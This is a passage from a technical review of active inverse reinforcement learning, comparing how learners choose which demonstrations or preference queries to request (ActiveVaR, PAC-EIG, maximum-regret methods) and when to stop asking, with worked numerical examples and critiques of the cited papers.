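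This takes little extra computation. The sampler has already computed the optimal values under each reward, so the learner only has to evaluate one policy under each. The learner can also ask for critiques by showing the user what the apprentice would do from the riskiest state. In an 8 × 8 gridworld with 48 features, choosing a trajectory this way took 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for ARC, Cui and Niekum's critique method.

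A small gridworld shows how ActiveVaR differs from policy entropy. Its cells are white, yellow, green or blue, the agent starts on white, and the one demonstration moves from white to green. Both methods first query the white cell in the bottom right corner. Policy entropy then selects another cell next to a blue one, where the expert's action is uncertain. But an agent starting anywhere on that side of the grid has to cross blue, so every policy incurs the same penalty for blue, and that penalty contributes nothing to regret. ActiveVaR instead queries a cell next to a yellow one.

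ActiveVaR also gives a score of zero to the jail that trapped the learner using predictive action entropy. The agent can never leave the jail and every action there has the same effect, so all policies do equally well once the agent is inside.

In another experiment, a robot learned where to place a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. It generated 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked for a demonstration in the riskiest one. Here, though, Brown and colleagues measured risk as the distance between the robot's chosen position and the best position under each sampled reward, which captures disagreement between policies. A position 10 cm from the best one counts the same whether the vase ends up slightly off centre or on top of a plate.

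### A minor choice before a major one

The value at risk in a state is how much the apprentice might lose from that state onward, which can differ from how much an answer there would help. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. In the second, one action gives 10 and the other −10, and both end the task. The learner knows these numbers but not which action has which reward, and all possibilities are equally likely.

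The apprentice loses 4 if it makes the wrong minor choice and 20 if it makes the wrong major choice. Starting from the minor choice, it gets both wrong with probability 1/4, so the value at risk there, at α = 0.9, is 4 + 20γ, compared with 20 at the major choice. ActiveVaR therefore queries the minor choice when 4 + 20γ is greater than 20, which happens when γ exceeds 0.8. Bajgar and colleagues give the two values as 2 + 10γ and 10, the regrets of an apprentice that chooses at random, but the threshold for γ is the same.

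Suppose the apprentice is equally likely to start in either state. Its expected regret is 2 + 10γ if it starts at the minor choice and 10 if it starts at the major one, which averages 6 + 5γ. The paper mistakenly prints 6 + 10γ, though its preceding expression simplifies to 6 + 5γ. If the expert's answer settles the choice it was asked about, expected regret changes as follows.

| | Ask about the minor choice | Ask about the major choice |
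|---|---|---|
| Value at risk there | 4 + 20γ | 20 |
| Expected regret after the answer | 5 + 5γ | 1 |
| Fall in expected regret | 1 | 5 + 5γ |
| The same fall with γ = 0.9 | 1 | 9.5 |

With γ = 0.9, ActiveVaR ranks the question about the minor choice higher, by 22 to 20, although the other question would reduce expected regret 9.5 times as much. The slip understates the objection, because starting from 6 + 10γ would make the question about the minor choice appear to reduce expected regret by 5.5 instead of 1.

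In this example, ActiveVaR asks only one question before it reaches the major choice. Once the learner knows the right minor choice, the value at risk there falls to 20γ, or 18, and ActiveVaR asks about the major choice next. If two minor choices came before the major one, it would ask about both first.

The objection also holds only if the expert demonstrates a single action. If the expert demonstrated a whole trajectory starting from the minor choice, it would include the major choice too, so ActiveVaR's question would be the best available.

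Bajgar and colleagues suggest a simple repair, which is to replace regret with immediate regret. This is the value lost by taking the apprentice's action once and acting optimally from then on:

V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

It counts only the mistake made in the state itself. Its value at risk is 4 at the minor choice and 20 at the major one, so the learner asks about the major choice. They still consider ActiveVaR a strong method, and it performed well in their experiments.

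### PAC-EIG

Bajgar and colleagues build their method on immediate regret and expected information gain. They first considered asking whichever question would reveal most about the apprentice's total regret. This fails when the learner knows the size of the regret but not which action would remove it. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of those two is better. The apprentice takes the action worth 0, because the others are worth −25 on average. Its regret is certain to be 50, so no question can provide information about it, yet the expert's answer would show the apprentice how to earn 50 more.

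They solve this by comparing the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. For each state s and action a, the learner computes

R(s, a) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s))),

and puts the result into one of three categories. The apprentice's action is correct relative to a if R(s, a) is zero, approximately correct if it is below ε(1 − γ), and incorrect otherwise. Here ε is the total regret the designer will tolerate. An agent that loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step loses less than ε in total, because the discount factors 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ).

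PAC-EIG is the expected information gain about all these categories together, E:

α(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D).

In the earlier pair of one-step choices, the dangerous action scores zero under PAC-EIG because the learner already knows that avoiding it is correct. The open choice scores 0.030 nats, the same as under Reward-EIG, so PAC-EIG selects the right question.

While it is learning, the apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, even if another action has a higher expected value. In the example with rewards of 50 and −100, it would take one of the two uncertain actions. The apprentice uses this policy only to choose questions. The policy ensures that its action always has a reasonable chance of being correct, which the method's guarantee requires.

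To estimate the score, the learner computes the categories under each sampled set of action values and groups the samples that give the same pattern. It then simulates expert trajectories and compares each trajectory's probability under its group's average policy with its probability under the average policy across all samples.

This estimate has a weakness in large problems. With 64 states and three alternatives in each, a pattern has 192 entries, so early in learning almost every sample is likely to have a unique pattern. Each group then contains one sample, and the estimate equals the Reward-EIG estimate. This may partly explain why plain PAC-EIG did no better than Reward-EIG in a 10 × 10 grid where the apprentice could start in only two places.

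PAC-EIG also does not account for how far a loss exceeds the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.01, a policy that could lose 0.02 and a policy that could lose 20 both count as incorrect, and the learner prefers to ask about the larger loss only to the extent that the expert's answers about it are more reliable. In the example with the minor and major choices, the two questions therefore score almost the same when β is high. At β = 0.5, a demonstration gives 0.33 nats of information about the minor choice and 0.69 about the major one, because the expert makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

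Bajgar and colleagues say that a large enough tolerance would also make PAC-EIG prefer the major choice. This is true for the categories they list in an appendix, where the lowest category covers every loss up to half the tolerance. Under their main definition, PAC-EIG still wouldn't prefer the major choice, because a loss of 4 would count as "approximately correct", which is a separate category from "correct".

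### Weighting by how often the apprentice visits a state

If the apprentice rarely reaches a state, a mistake there costs little. Its total regret is

Σ ν(s) × (V(s) − Q(s, π(s))),

where ν(s) is the expected discounted number of times it visits s. The weighted version of the method, νPAC-EIG, multiplies each R(s, a) by ν(s) before sorting it into a category. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.01. A loss of 0.15 is incorrect without the weight, but if ν(s) is 0.05, it becomes 0.0075 and counts as approximately correct. In the grid with two starting places, this weighting accounted for the method's advantage.

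With the weighting, however, the categories don't guarantee that total regret stays within the tolerance, because Bajgar and colleagues leave the thresholds unchanged. If each of 64 states contributes a weighted loss just under 0.01, every action counts as approximately correct, but the total regret is nearly 0.64, more than six times the tolerance. To get that guarantee, a designer would have to divide ε by the number of states instead. The learner can still check the regret of the finished policy directly from its posterior samples.

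*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a similar weighting to decide which state-action pairs a person should label with a reward. It derives a bound on how far the learner's policy falls short of the best one. The bound weights uncertainty about each pair's reward in proportion to how often the optimal policy would visit that pair. The learner doesn't know the optimal policy, so the method approximates these visits. The method also gives less weight to a label when existing labels already cover similar features.

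### Why PAC-EIG must eventually succeed

The earlier bound of about 1.5 trillion questions comes from a three-step proof by Bajgar and colleagues that a learner using PAC-EIG will reach a policy whose regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The numbers here are for 64 states, four actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1.

1. **Some state must be in doubt.** If the apprentice's regret is at least ε with probability δ, then under each of those rewards it must lose at least ε(1− γ) in some state. This may be a different state for different rewards, but there are only 64 of them. At least one state must therefore have a probability of δ/64, or about 0.0016, that the apprentice's action there loses 0.01 or more.
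2. **A demonstration there must be informative.** The apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal, so it has at least a one in four chance of being right. If it is wrong by 0.01 or more, the expert takes some better action at least 2% more often than the apprentice's, since exp(0.02) is about 1.02. The two possibilities predict slightly different behaviour, so a demonstration helps to distinguish them. The proof shows that it provides at least 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats on average.
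3. **The learner can't keep gaining information forever.** Counting every action the apprentice might take, there are 64 × 4 × 3 = 768 comparisons with three possible categories each. Their entropy is at most 768 × ln 3, or about 844 nats. Every question asked before the learner succeeds removes at least the minimum amount on average, so the expected number of questions is at most 844 divided by 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

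With S states and A actions, the bound is

4 ln 3 × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²),

which comes to about 2.4 × 10¹² demonstrations. An expert who gave one answer per second would need about 75,000 years. The 8 × 8 grids in the paper's experiments also let the agent stay where it was, and with five actions the bound rises to about 15 trillion.

The expert's noise explains only part of this number. As β grows without limit, the bound falls to 933 million. But 64 answers from a perfectly optimal expert, one for each state, would be enough, because each answer reveals an optimal action. The rest of the number comes from worst-case assumptions, such as uncertainty spread across all the states and a loss barely large enough to matter.

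The theorem doesn't predict how many questions a learner will need, but it does rule out asking uninformative questions forever, as the learner using predictive action entropy did in the jail. A demonstration that reveals something about the three categories reveals at least as much about the reward, so the first two steps of the argument would also work for Reward-EIG. The third step would not, because it requires a finite amount to learn. The categories give PAC-EIG that limit, but a learner using Reward-EIG can keep refining a continuous reward indefinitely.

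### Questions about preferences

Regret can also guide questions that don't involve demonstrations. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses it without a probability distribution over rewards. The learner keeps an upper and a lower limit for each reward, and asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a reward is at least 0.5. It finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret under the current limits, along with the rewards that would give that policy its greatest regret. It uses both to choose which reward to ask about next.

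Suppose each of two actions has a reward between 0 and 1. The safest policy picks between them at random and can lose at most 0.5. If the user says that the first action is worth at least 0.5, the safest policy takes it two thirds of the time, and the most it can lose falls to one third. This limit holds for every reward consistent with the answers, but calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation. Finding the worst reward for a given policy requires solving an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so Regan and Boutilier also use approximations.

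Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, apply the idea to a user who compares two paths a robot could take. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to learn the weights. If path P is best under weights w_P and path Q is best under w_Q, the regret of P under w_Q is the ratio

r(w_P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / cost of Q under w_Q.

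The method works as follows:

1. Sample a set of possible weights and find the best path for each.
2. Score each pair by P(w_P) × P(w_Q) × (r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P)), where P(w) is the posterior probability of the weights.
3. Show the user the two paths with the highest score and ask which is better.
4. Update the probabilities, and repeat for a fixed number of questions. Then return the best path for the average weights.

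The score is high when either path could plausibly be the best and choosing the wrong one would lose a lot of reward. The two paths in such a pair are also easy to tell apart. In a driving simulation, simulated users picked the path they really preferred 94% of the time when the robot chose its questions by this score, compared with 84% when it chose them by information gain about the weights. The update is crude because it assumes that users err equally often however similar the paths are.

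Using a ratio creates two problems. The ratio stays the same when all the weights double, and it changes when every path gets the same extra cost. If P costs 20 and Q costs 10, the ratio is 2. Adding 10 to both lowers it to 1.5, although the choice between them is the same. The user's comparisons provide no information about such a constant, so the ratio depends on how the designer defined the features.

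The other problem is that the ratio is 1, not 0, when nothing is at stake. Suppose there are three possible sets of weights, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Under the first two, path P is best and path Q costs 1.5 times as much. Under the third, Q is best and P costs twice as much. Comparing P with Q scores 0.4 × 0.2 × (2 + 1.5) = 0.28. Comparing P with itself, using the first two sets of weights, scores 0.4 × 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.32, so the method as written would choose this pointless question. Subtracting 1 from each ratio changes the scores to 0.12 and 0, which ranks the questions correctly. In their driving tests, where paths earned rewards instead of costs, Wilde and colleagues used a version that scores identical paths as 0.

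Lindner and colleagues point out that the method only lets the robot ask for comparisons between paths that might be optimal. This restriction matters less if the robot will ask just one question. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) show that when a question asks a user to pick a favourite from a set of products, the set that makes the most valuable question is also the best set to recommend. Similarly, Cohn proves that if an agent can ask any question with a given number of possible answers, the most valuable one always asks the user to choose between ways for the agent to behave.

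The value of such a question is easy to compute when the user answers reliably. In the example with three sets of weights, suppose the best path always costs 10. Without asking, the robot should take P, which costs 12 on average. If it asks the user to choose between P and Q, it will always take the better one, a path that costs 10. The question is therefore worth 2, and a question comparing P with itself is worth 0.

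## Deciding when enough demonstrations have been given

A stopping rule compares some quantity with a threshold, and a designer needs to know what the threshold permits to choose it sensibly. A threshold on regret limits how much value the apprentice may lose. Most other rules use a less direct measure, such as the information expected from the next answer or the number of demonstrations since the policy last changed, so the designer has to guess how the threshold relates to the apprentice's performance.

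### Thresholds on uncertainty

The two-action task ruled out the simplest stopping rules. Reward variance may never fall below its threshold, while joint entropy eventually falls below any threshold, but when it does so depends on the units.

A policy entropy of zero means that all the sampled policies agree. Brown and colleagues object that Lopes and colleagues offer no semantically meaningful stopping condition based on policy entropy. But with greedy policies and two actions, a designer can convert the entropy into a probability. For example, an entropy of 0.29 bits means that 95% of the sampled rewards favour the same action. Melo and Lopes's threshold on the leading action has a similar meaning.

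These thresholds don't account for how bad a mistake would be. A 5% chance of taking a slightly longer route and a 5% chance of driving off a cliff give the same policy entropy. When two actions are equally good, the learner may also keep requesting demonstrations of them even though it would lose nothing by picking either.

### Unchanged policies and held-out demonstrations

Trinh and colleagues compared their stopping rule with two they adapted from supervised learning. Under the first, the learner stops once its policy has stayed the same for p consecutive demonstrations.

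A learner's policy can stay the same because the demonstrations happen to agree with its guesses. Suppose a task has 100 separate two-action choices. The learner starts with a guess for each, and a perfect expert demonstrates one choice at a time. Each guess has an even chance of being right, so with p = 3 the learner has a one in eight chance of stopping after three demonstrations, while the other 97 choices are still guesses. An expert who shows the same thing three times also gives the learner no reason to change its policy.

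Under the second rule, the learner sets aside every i-th demonstration and stops when its policy matches all of them. This tests the policy, but weakly. A policy that is wrong in 10% of states has a 59% chance of matching five held-out demonstrations from random states. To be 95% confident of catching such a policy, the learner needs 29 held-out demonstrations, which means 145 in total if it sets aside every fifth one. Even then, the test only estimates how often the policy is wrong, although one wrong action can matter more than ten others.

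The second rule can also keep a learner with a good policy from stopping. If the expert errs 10% of the time, ten held-out demonstrations include at least one mistake with probability 0.65, and the learner would have to copy it to stop. The rule has the same effect when two actions are equally good and the expert picks the one the learner didn't.

### When a question costs more than it is worth

Another approach is to stop when no remaining question is worth its cost. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, apply this to a robot that shows people two or more trajectories and asks which they prefer. Each question Q has a cost c(Q), which might represent the user's time or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot finds the question with the highest value of

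expected information gain about the reward − c(Q),

and stops if even that value is negative.

They prove that this rule maximises total information minus total cost. Answers partly repeat one another, so on average a question adds no more information as part of a list than it would alone. If every question costs more than it would reveal alone, every list of questions also costs more than it reveals.

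The proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance. A robot that picks its second question after hearing the first answer can sometimes do better. Suppose a user cares about either a robot's speed or its distance from obstacles, and wants either more or less of it, with all four possibilities equally likely. She answers reliably when asked about the one she cares about and at random when asked about the other, so a question about either is worth 0.5 bits. The robot can also ask which of the two she cares about. She answers that correctly 89% of the time, so it is also worth 0.5 bits. If each question carries a penalty of 0.6 bits, a robot following the rule stops before asking anything. But if it asks which one she cares about and then asks about the one she names, the second question is worth 0.89 bits, and the two together provide 1.39 bits against a total penalty of 1.2.

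A larger difficulty is that the designer has to state the cost in bits. Bıyık and colleagues set the constant in their cost function by simulating 100 users whose true preferences they knew. For each user, they found the point where the learned reward had almost stopped getting closer to the true one, and chose the constant that would have stopped the robot there. They then tested the average of these constants on 100 new simulated users. In all four test environments, the robot stopped with close to the best possible total of information minus cost. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) includes the same test and result. The experiment shows that the rule works once it has been calibrated, which here required knowing the true rewards.

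Even a well-calibrated threshold on information gain does not correspond to a fixed level of regret. In the two-action task, a learner with a threshold of 0.005 nats per demonstration stops after about 100 demonstrations, whether the actions differ in value by 1 or are worth the same. Expected regret at that point is below 0.0000001 if the values differ by 1 and about 0.08 if they are equal.

Cohn and colleagues' expected myopic gain needs no conversion because both it and the cost of a question are in units of reward. But a learner that relies on it can stop too early. In the earlier example where the learner was 80% sure which action was better, the gain was zero, so the learner would stop with an expected regret of 0.1 even if questions cost almost nothing.

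Both cost rules determine whether the apprentice should ask the expert again, not whether it is ready. If the expert's time is expensive enough, the apprentice can rightly stop asking while its policy is still too risky to deploy.

### Stopping when regret is low enough

Regan and Boutilier used worst-case regret to decide when to stop asking questions about a reward. One of their strategies chooses questions by halving the widest remaining interval, so the learner needs to calculate regret only to decide whether to stop. A learner can therefore use one measure to choose questions and another to decide when to stop.

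ActiveVaR uses value at risk both to choose which demonstrations to request and to decide when to stop. It stops when the highest value at risk from any starting state falls below a threshold ε. This is stricter than bounding regret averaged over starting states. If the apprentice would lose 10 from one state in a hundred and nothing from the others, its average regret is 0.1, but ActiveVaR would continue unless ε were above 10. This rule suits a robot that people might switch on anywhere.

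Bajgar and colleagues could also have used their PAC criterion as a stopping rule, but in their experiments the learner used up a fixed budget of demonstrations.

All of these thresholds are in raw units of reward. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these may be hard to choose, and suggest dividing regret by the value of the optimal policy. The result then depends on the reward's zero point. If the optimal policy is worth 10 and the apprentice's is worth 8, the loss is 20%. Adding 100 to both values reduces it to 1.8%. If the values are −10 and −12, as they might be in a task with only penalties, the loss is −20%, which is below any positive threshold, so the learner would stop immediately.

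Trinh and colleagues divide by a difference instead:

normalised regret = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random),

where V* is the value of the optimal policy, V^π that of the learner's policy and V^random that of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. A normalised regret of 0 means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random.

Suppose the three values are 12, 11 and 2. Normalised regret is then (12 − 11)/(12 − 2) = 1/10. Adding 100 to every value changes neither difference, and nor does potential-based shaping. Doubling every value gives 2/20, which is still 1/10. The two earlier terrain rewards, where raw regret was five times as large under one as under the other, now give the same normalised regret.

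After each new demonstration, the learner finds the optimal policy for the most probable reward. It then uses Brown and Niekum's order-statistic method to bound the value at risk of that policy's normalised regret at α = 0.95, and stops if the bound is at most ε.

With ε = 0.1, the learner stops when it estimates a 95% probability that its policy loses no more than a tenth of what a random policy would lose.

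How strict a threshold on normalised regret is depends on how badly a random policy does. Suppose the reward counts only collisions, and the optimal driver has none while a random driver has 40. A normalised regret of 0.1 then allows four collisions.

Normalising also brings back the problem of ties in tasks where the choice of policy makes little difference to reward. In the two-action task, picking the worse action loses the whole difference between the rewards, while a random policy loses half of it on average. Normalised regret is therefore 2 after a wrong choice and 0 after a right one, however small the difference. The next table shows when several rules would stop in that task, assuming that the demonstrator picks each action exactly as often as its probability predicts.

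| Stop when | Demonstrations if the actions differ by 1 | Demonstrations if they are worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each reward is below 0.4 | never | never |
| Joint entropy is below 0 | about 740 | about 580 |
| Expected information gain is below 0.005 nats | about 100 | about 100 |
| Chance of picking the worse action is below 5% | about 14 | never |
| Value at risk of regret is at most 0.1 | about 12 | about 1,080 |
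| Value at risk of normalised regret is at most 0.1 | about 14 | never |

In a larger task, the other choices usually prevent this. Suppose the apprentice also faces a choice where one action is known to be better by 10. A random policy loses 5 there, so a mistake of 0.1 elsewhere adds only about 0.02 to normalised regret.

### Simulations in four domains

Trinh and colleagues tested their rule in a gridworld, a driving task with a looping road, a simulated moon landing and "Lavaworld", where a robot must reach a goal smoothly without touching lava. In the first two tasks, which have discrete states, the simulated expert gave optimal actions from random states. In the other two, which have continuous states, it gave optimal trajectories from random starting points. The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. For each of the two rival rules, they tried five settings and kept the two settings that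 best balanced accuracy against the number of demonstrations needed.

They scored each rule by its F1 score, which is 1 if the learner makes no mistakes and falls when the learner stops with a regret above ε or continues with a regret below ε. In the discrete tasks, the regret rule scored close to 1.00 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The unchanged-policy rule needed few demonstrations there but had a much lower F1 score, because the learner often stopped with a bad policy. In the continuous tasks, the most probable reward kept changing as demonstrations arrived, so both other rules needed many more demonstrations than the regret rule.

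The statistical tests only partly supported the hypothesis that the regret rule would be more accurate than both rivals. It was significantly more accurate than the unchanged-policy rule but not the held-out rule. Trinh and colleagues report strong evidence for their second hypothesis, that the regret rule would need fewer demonstrations, but in the discrete tasks the unchanged-policy rule needed fewer, with a median difference of 12%.

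The regret rule still used a lot of data in the discrete tasks. In the user study, with a threshold of 0.3, it required demonstrations in about a quarter of the states. Trinh and colleagues describe this as over 60% fewer than in the simulations, so the simulated learner must have seen demonstrations in more than half of the states.

When the learner chose the states, it needed 13% fewer on average, with no loss of accuracy. As in ActiveVaR, it asked about the state with the highest value at risk, which it calculated from raw rather than normalised regret. Trinh and colleagues considered normalising unnecessary for comparing states, but it can change the ranking because each sampled reward has its own divisor. The ranking stays the same only when states are compared under a single reward. Suppose a mistake in one state loses 3 under a reward where a random policy loses 10, and a mistake in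 another loses 2 under a reward where a random policy loses 1. The first loss is larger before normalising, but the second is nearly seven times as large afterwards. A learner that has to reduce normalised regret might therefore need fewer demonstrations if it asked about the second state.

### The user study

Eleven people then taught a simulated agent in the gridworld and driving tasks, once with each stopping rule, without knowing which rule was in use. They taught a given reward function in the gridworld and wrote their own for the driving task. After the agent stopped asking for demonstrations, they rated from 1 to 5 how well its policy matched what they had intended.

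| | Regret bound | Unchanged policy | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states demonstrated, gridworld | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Share of states demonstrated, driving | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Average rating, gridworld | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Average rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either alternative in both tasks. The differences in ratings weren't significant, though with 11 participants the study could easily have missed a real difference.

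Trinh and colleagues suggest that people needed fewer demonstrations than the simulated expert because they chose informative ones. This explanation fits a separate simulation, in which the learner needed more demonstrations before it stopped when they were redundant or fitted many possible rewards. Under the regret rule, the learner therefore continues when an unchanged policy could be misleading.

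### Percentage improvement over a baseline

Sometimes a robot already has a safe but mediocre policy, and its owner wants to know when demonstrations have produced a better one. For this case, Trinh and colleagues propose a second criterion:

improvement = (V^π − V^base) / V^base.

The learner calculates this improvement under every sampled reward and stops when a lower bound on the 5th percentile of the results exceeds the required improvement. In the same four domains, the F1 scores for required improvements of 20%, 40% and 60% were 1.00, 0.97 and 0.95 in the discrete tasks. In the continuous tasks, the F1 score was 0.99 for all three.

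The numerator is the difference between two policies' values, so a constant added to both cancels, but the denominator is the baseline's value alone. If the new policy is worth 12 and the baseline 10, the improvement is 20%. Adding 90 to both makes them 102 and 100, and the improvement falls to 2%. In a task that never ends, the criterion depends on a constant that no demonstration can reveal, a dependence that normalised regret had removed.

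Trinh and colleagues require the squares of the reward weights to add up to 1, which limits the constant but doesn't always determine it. Suppose a never-ending task has two kinds of terrain, γ is 0.9, and the learner knows β. Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 satisfy the constraint, and so do −0.6 and −0.8. Both pairs make the first terrain better by 0.2 per step, so they give every demonstration the same probability. With a uniform prior, they remain equally probable however many demonstrations the learner sees. The table compares a robot that stays on the better terrain with a baseline that stays on the worse one.

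| Weights | Value of the robot's policy | Value of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 8 | 6 | 33% |
| −0.6 and −0.8 | −6 | −8 | −25% |

The robot's policy is better by 2 in both cases, but when the values are negative, the formula turns the improvement into a loss. Since half of the posterior gives −25%, the 5th percentile stays at −25%, and a robot that had to show any improvement at all would never decide it had enough demonstrations.

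The high F1 scores show that this problem didn't ruin the criterion in the tasks Trinh and colleagues tested. A designer can rule it out by fixing the offset, for example by setting the reward of an empty stretch of road to zero, or by using a prior that allows only positive rewards. Such a prior excludes the negative weights in the example, but the percentage then depends on an assumption rather than on anything the expert did. It is safer to keep the formula for normalised regret and replace the random policy with the baseline. In the example, this gives 0 under both sets of weights, which is correct because the robot has closed the whole gap between the baseline and the optimal policy.

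### Checking after every demonstration

A learner that checks its bound after every demonstration has many chances to stop by mistake. These repeated checks affect the two kinds of probability involved differently.

Trinh and colleagues choose an order statistic that lies above the true quantile of the posterior with 95% confidence. They calculate its position once and use it at every check, each time with new samples. If each check has a 5% chance of giving too low a bound, the chance of at least one such error over 20 independent checks is 64%.

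These errors are usually small. With 1,000 independent samples and the 962nd smallest regret as the bound, the lowest of 20 bounds will typically lie near the 95th percentile of the posterior and rarely below the 94th. These errors matter only if the true value at risk is just above ε.

Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, shows how to control the sampling error from repeated checks. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to an unknown function using few evaluations, and Wilson's rule stops the search when the best input found is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. Wilson splits δ between uncertainty under the model and sampling error, then divides the sampling error's share among all the checks. With 20 checks and a 5% total chance of sampling error, each check is allowed a 0.25% chance. A learner with 1,000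 samples would then use the 969th smallest regret instead of the 962nd. The minimum number of samples would rise from 59 for a single check to 117.

The second probability is the posterior probability that regret is at most ε. If the model is correct, checking this probability repeatedly doesn't distort it, because the posterior depends on the demonstrations and not on the learner's reason for stopping. The model is correct when true rewards are drawn from the learner's prior and demonstrators behave as the learner assumes. If learners on many such tasks stop only when the probability is at least 95%, then at least 95% of those that stop will have regret of at most ε, however often they checked.

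de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe a simulation of this effect by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. Each of 40,000 simulated experiments continued until the odds between two hypotheses reached 10 to 1 or it had collected 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with any given odds, the proportion in which each hypothesis was true matched those odds. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that this holds for other stopping rules too.

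It holds only on average over the prior. Suppose a learner in the two-action task stops once it is 95% sure which action is better. If the true difference is tiny, random runs in the demonstrator's choices will eventually make it that sure, and it will be wrong almost half the time. It is almost always right when the difference is large, which makes up for this in the average. The mistakes add little raw regret, but each one has a normalised regret of 2.

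De Heide and Grünwald therefore warn against relying on this result when the prior is a convenient default that nobody believes. Trinh and colleagues use such a default, a uniform prior over reward weights. If most buyers of a household robot have preferences for which the bound tends to be too low, more than 5% of their robots could stop too early, and each additional check gives a robot another chance to do so.

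Wilson's experiments show that a wrong model can make the search less reliable. When the search used the true model, it found a good enough input in 96% to 100% of runs, against a target of 95%. When it had to estimate the model's settings from the data, success fell to 88% and 92% on similar problems. On one standard test function it was 64%, because in a third of the runs the estimated model was too smooth and the search settled on the wrong peak. Wilson recommends more cautious priors and a large fixed budget in case a poor model keeps the search from stopping.

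A guarantee for one fixed true reward, rather than an average over a prior, needs a different kind of bound. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, derive stopping rules from regret bounds for a widely used search method. For IRL, Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the reward that, with probability 1 − δ, holds at every round after a warm-up period, so repeated checks do not weaken it. The length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward, so a learner using the bound to stop wouldn't know when it had become valid. Because they couldn't calculate that length, Villin and colleagues used the first third of the demonstration budget as the warm-up in their experiments.

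## Which measure learns a good policy from the fewest questions

The best measure depends mainly on how much of the environment the apprentice will use. When the apprentice always starts in one or two places, the learner does best if it weighs each mistake by how much reward the apprentice would lose from those starting points. When the apprentice may start anywhere, value at risk and expected information gain about the reward do about equally well, and both do better than policy entropy. Predictive action entropy sometimes leads the learner to ask only useless questions.

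Most of the direct comparisons come from three research groups. Each group drew true rewards at random, used a program as the expert to answer questions, and recorded after each answer how much value the apprentice's policy would lose.

| Task | Lowest loss | Higher loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle world, γ = 0.2, 0.9 or 0.999 | Expected myopic gain | Policy entropy | Cohn and colleagues |
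| Puddle world, γ = 0.99 | Expected myopic gain on the first question, policy entropy on the fourth and fifth | | Cohn and colleagues |
| 8 × 8 grid, expert gives single actions | ActiveVaR | Policy entropy, random questions | Brown and colleagues |
| 8 × 8 grid, expert critiques trajectories | ARC | ActiveVaR, then random questions | Brown and colleagues |
| 6 × 6 grid with a jail | Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG | Predictive action entropy | Bajgar and colleagues |
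| 10 × 10 grid, two starting cells | Visit-weighted PAC-EIG | PAC-EIG, Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR | Bajgar and colleagues |
| 8 × 8 grid, any starting cell | Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR | Policy entropy, predictive action entropy | Bajgar and colleagues |

### Where the apprentice starts and how far ahead it looks

In the puddle world of Cohn and colleagues, two sources gave off a reward or a penalty that faded with distance. Each source could be in any of 25 places and could be good or bad, which makes 2,500 combinations. Swapping the two sources changes nothing, so there are about 1,250 distinct rewards. The agent always started in the same cell and could ask five questions, each answered with one of four actions. Five answers have at most 4⁵ = 1,024 outcomes, which is too few to identify every possible reward, so the agent had to choose which parts of the reward to learn about.

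The discount factor determined which parts were worth knowing. A reward 20 moves away keeps almost none of its value at a discount factor of 0.2, 12% at 0.9, 82% at 0.99 and 98% at 0.999. At 0.2, expected myopic gain did better than policy entropy on all five questions, and policy entropy did about as well as random questions. However, every method's average loss was below 0.0007 in a task where a single step can earn a reward of 1, so the difference had little practical value.

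At a discount factor of 0.9, which Lopes and colleagues had used to test policy entropy, expected myopic gain still did better. At 0.99 the gap narrowed, and policy entropy had the lower loss after the fourth and fifth questions. Both the route and the destination matter at 0.99, so a learner loses little by spreading its questions evenly. Neither method plans its questions as a set, and the set that policy entropy chose happened to work better. At 0.999, expected myopic gain did better again because almost all the value came from the area around the goal. Cohn and colleagues had expected the trend toward policy entropy to continue.

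Bajgar and colleagues restricted the apprentice more directly, letting it start in only two cells of a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own random reward. The expert gave one action per question. With visit-weighted PAC-EIG, the apprentice's regret reached zero by the 50th question. Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR and unweighted PAC-EIG performed about equally well, and all left the apprentice with more regret.

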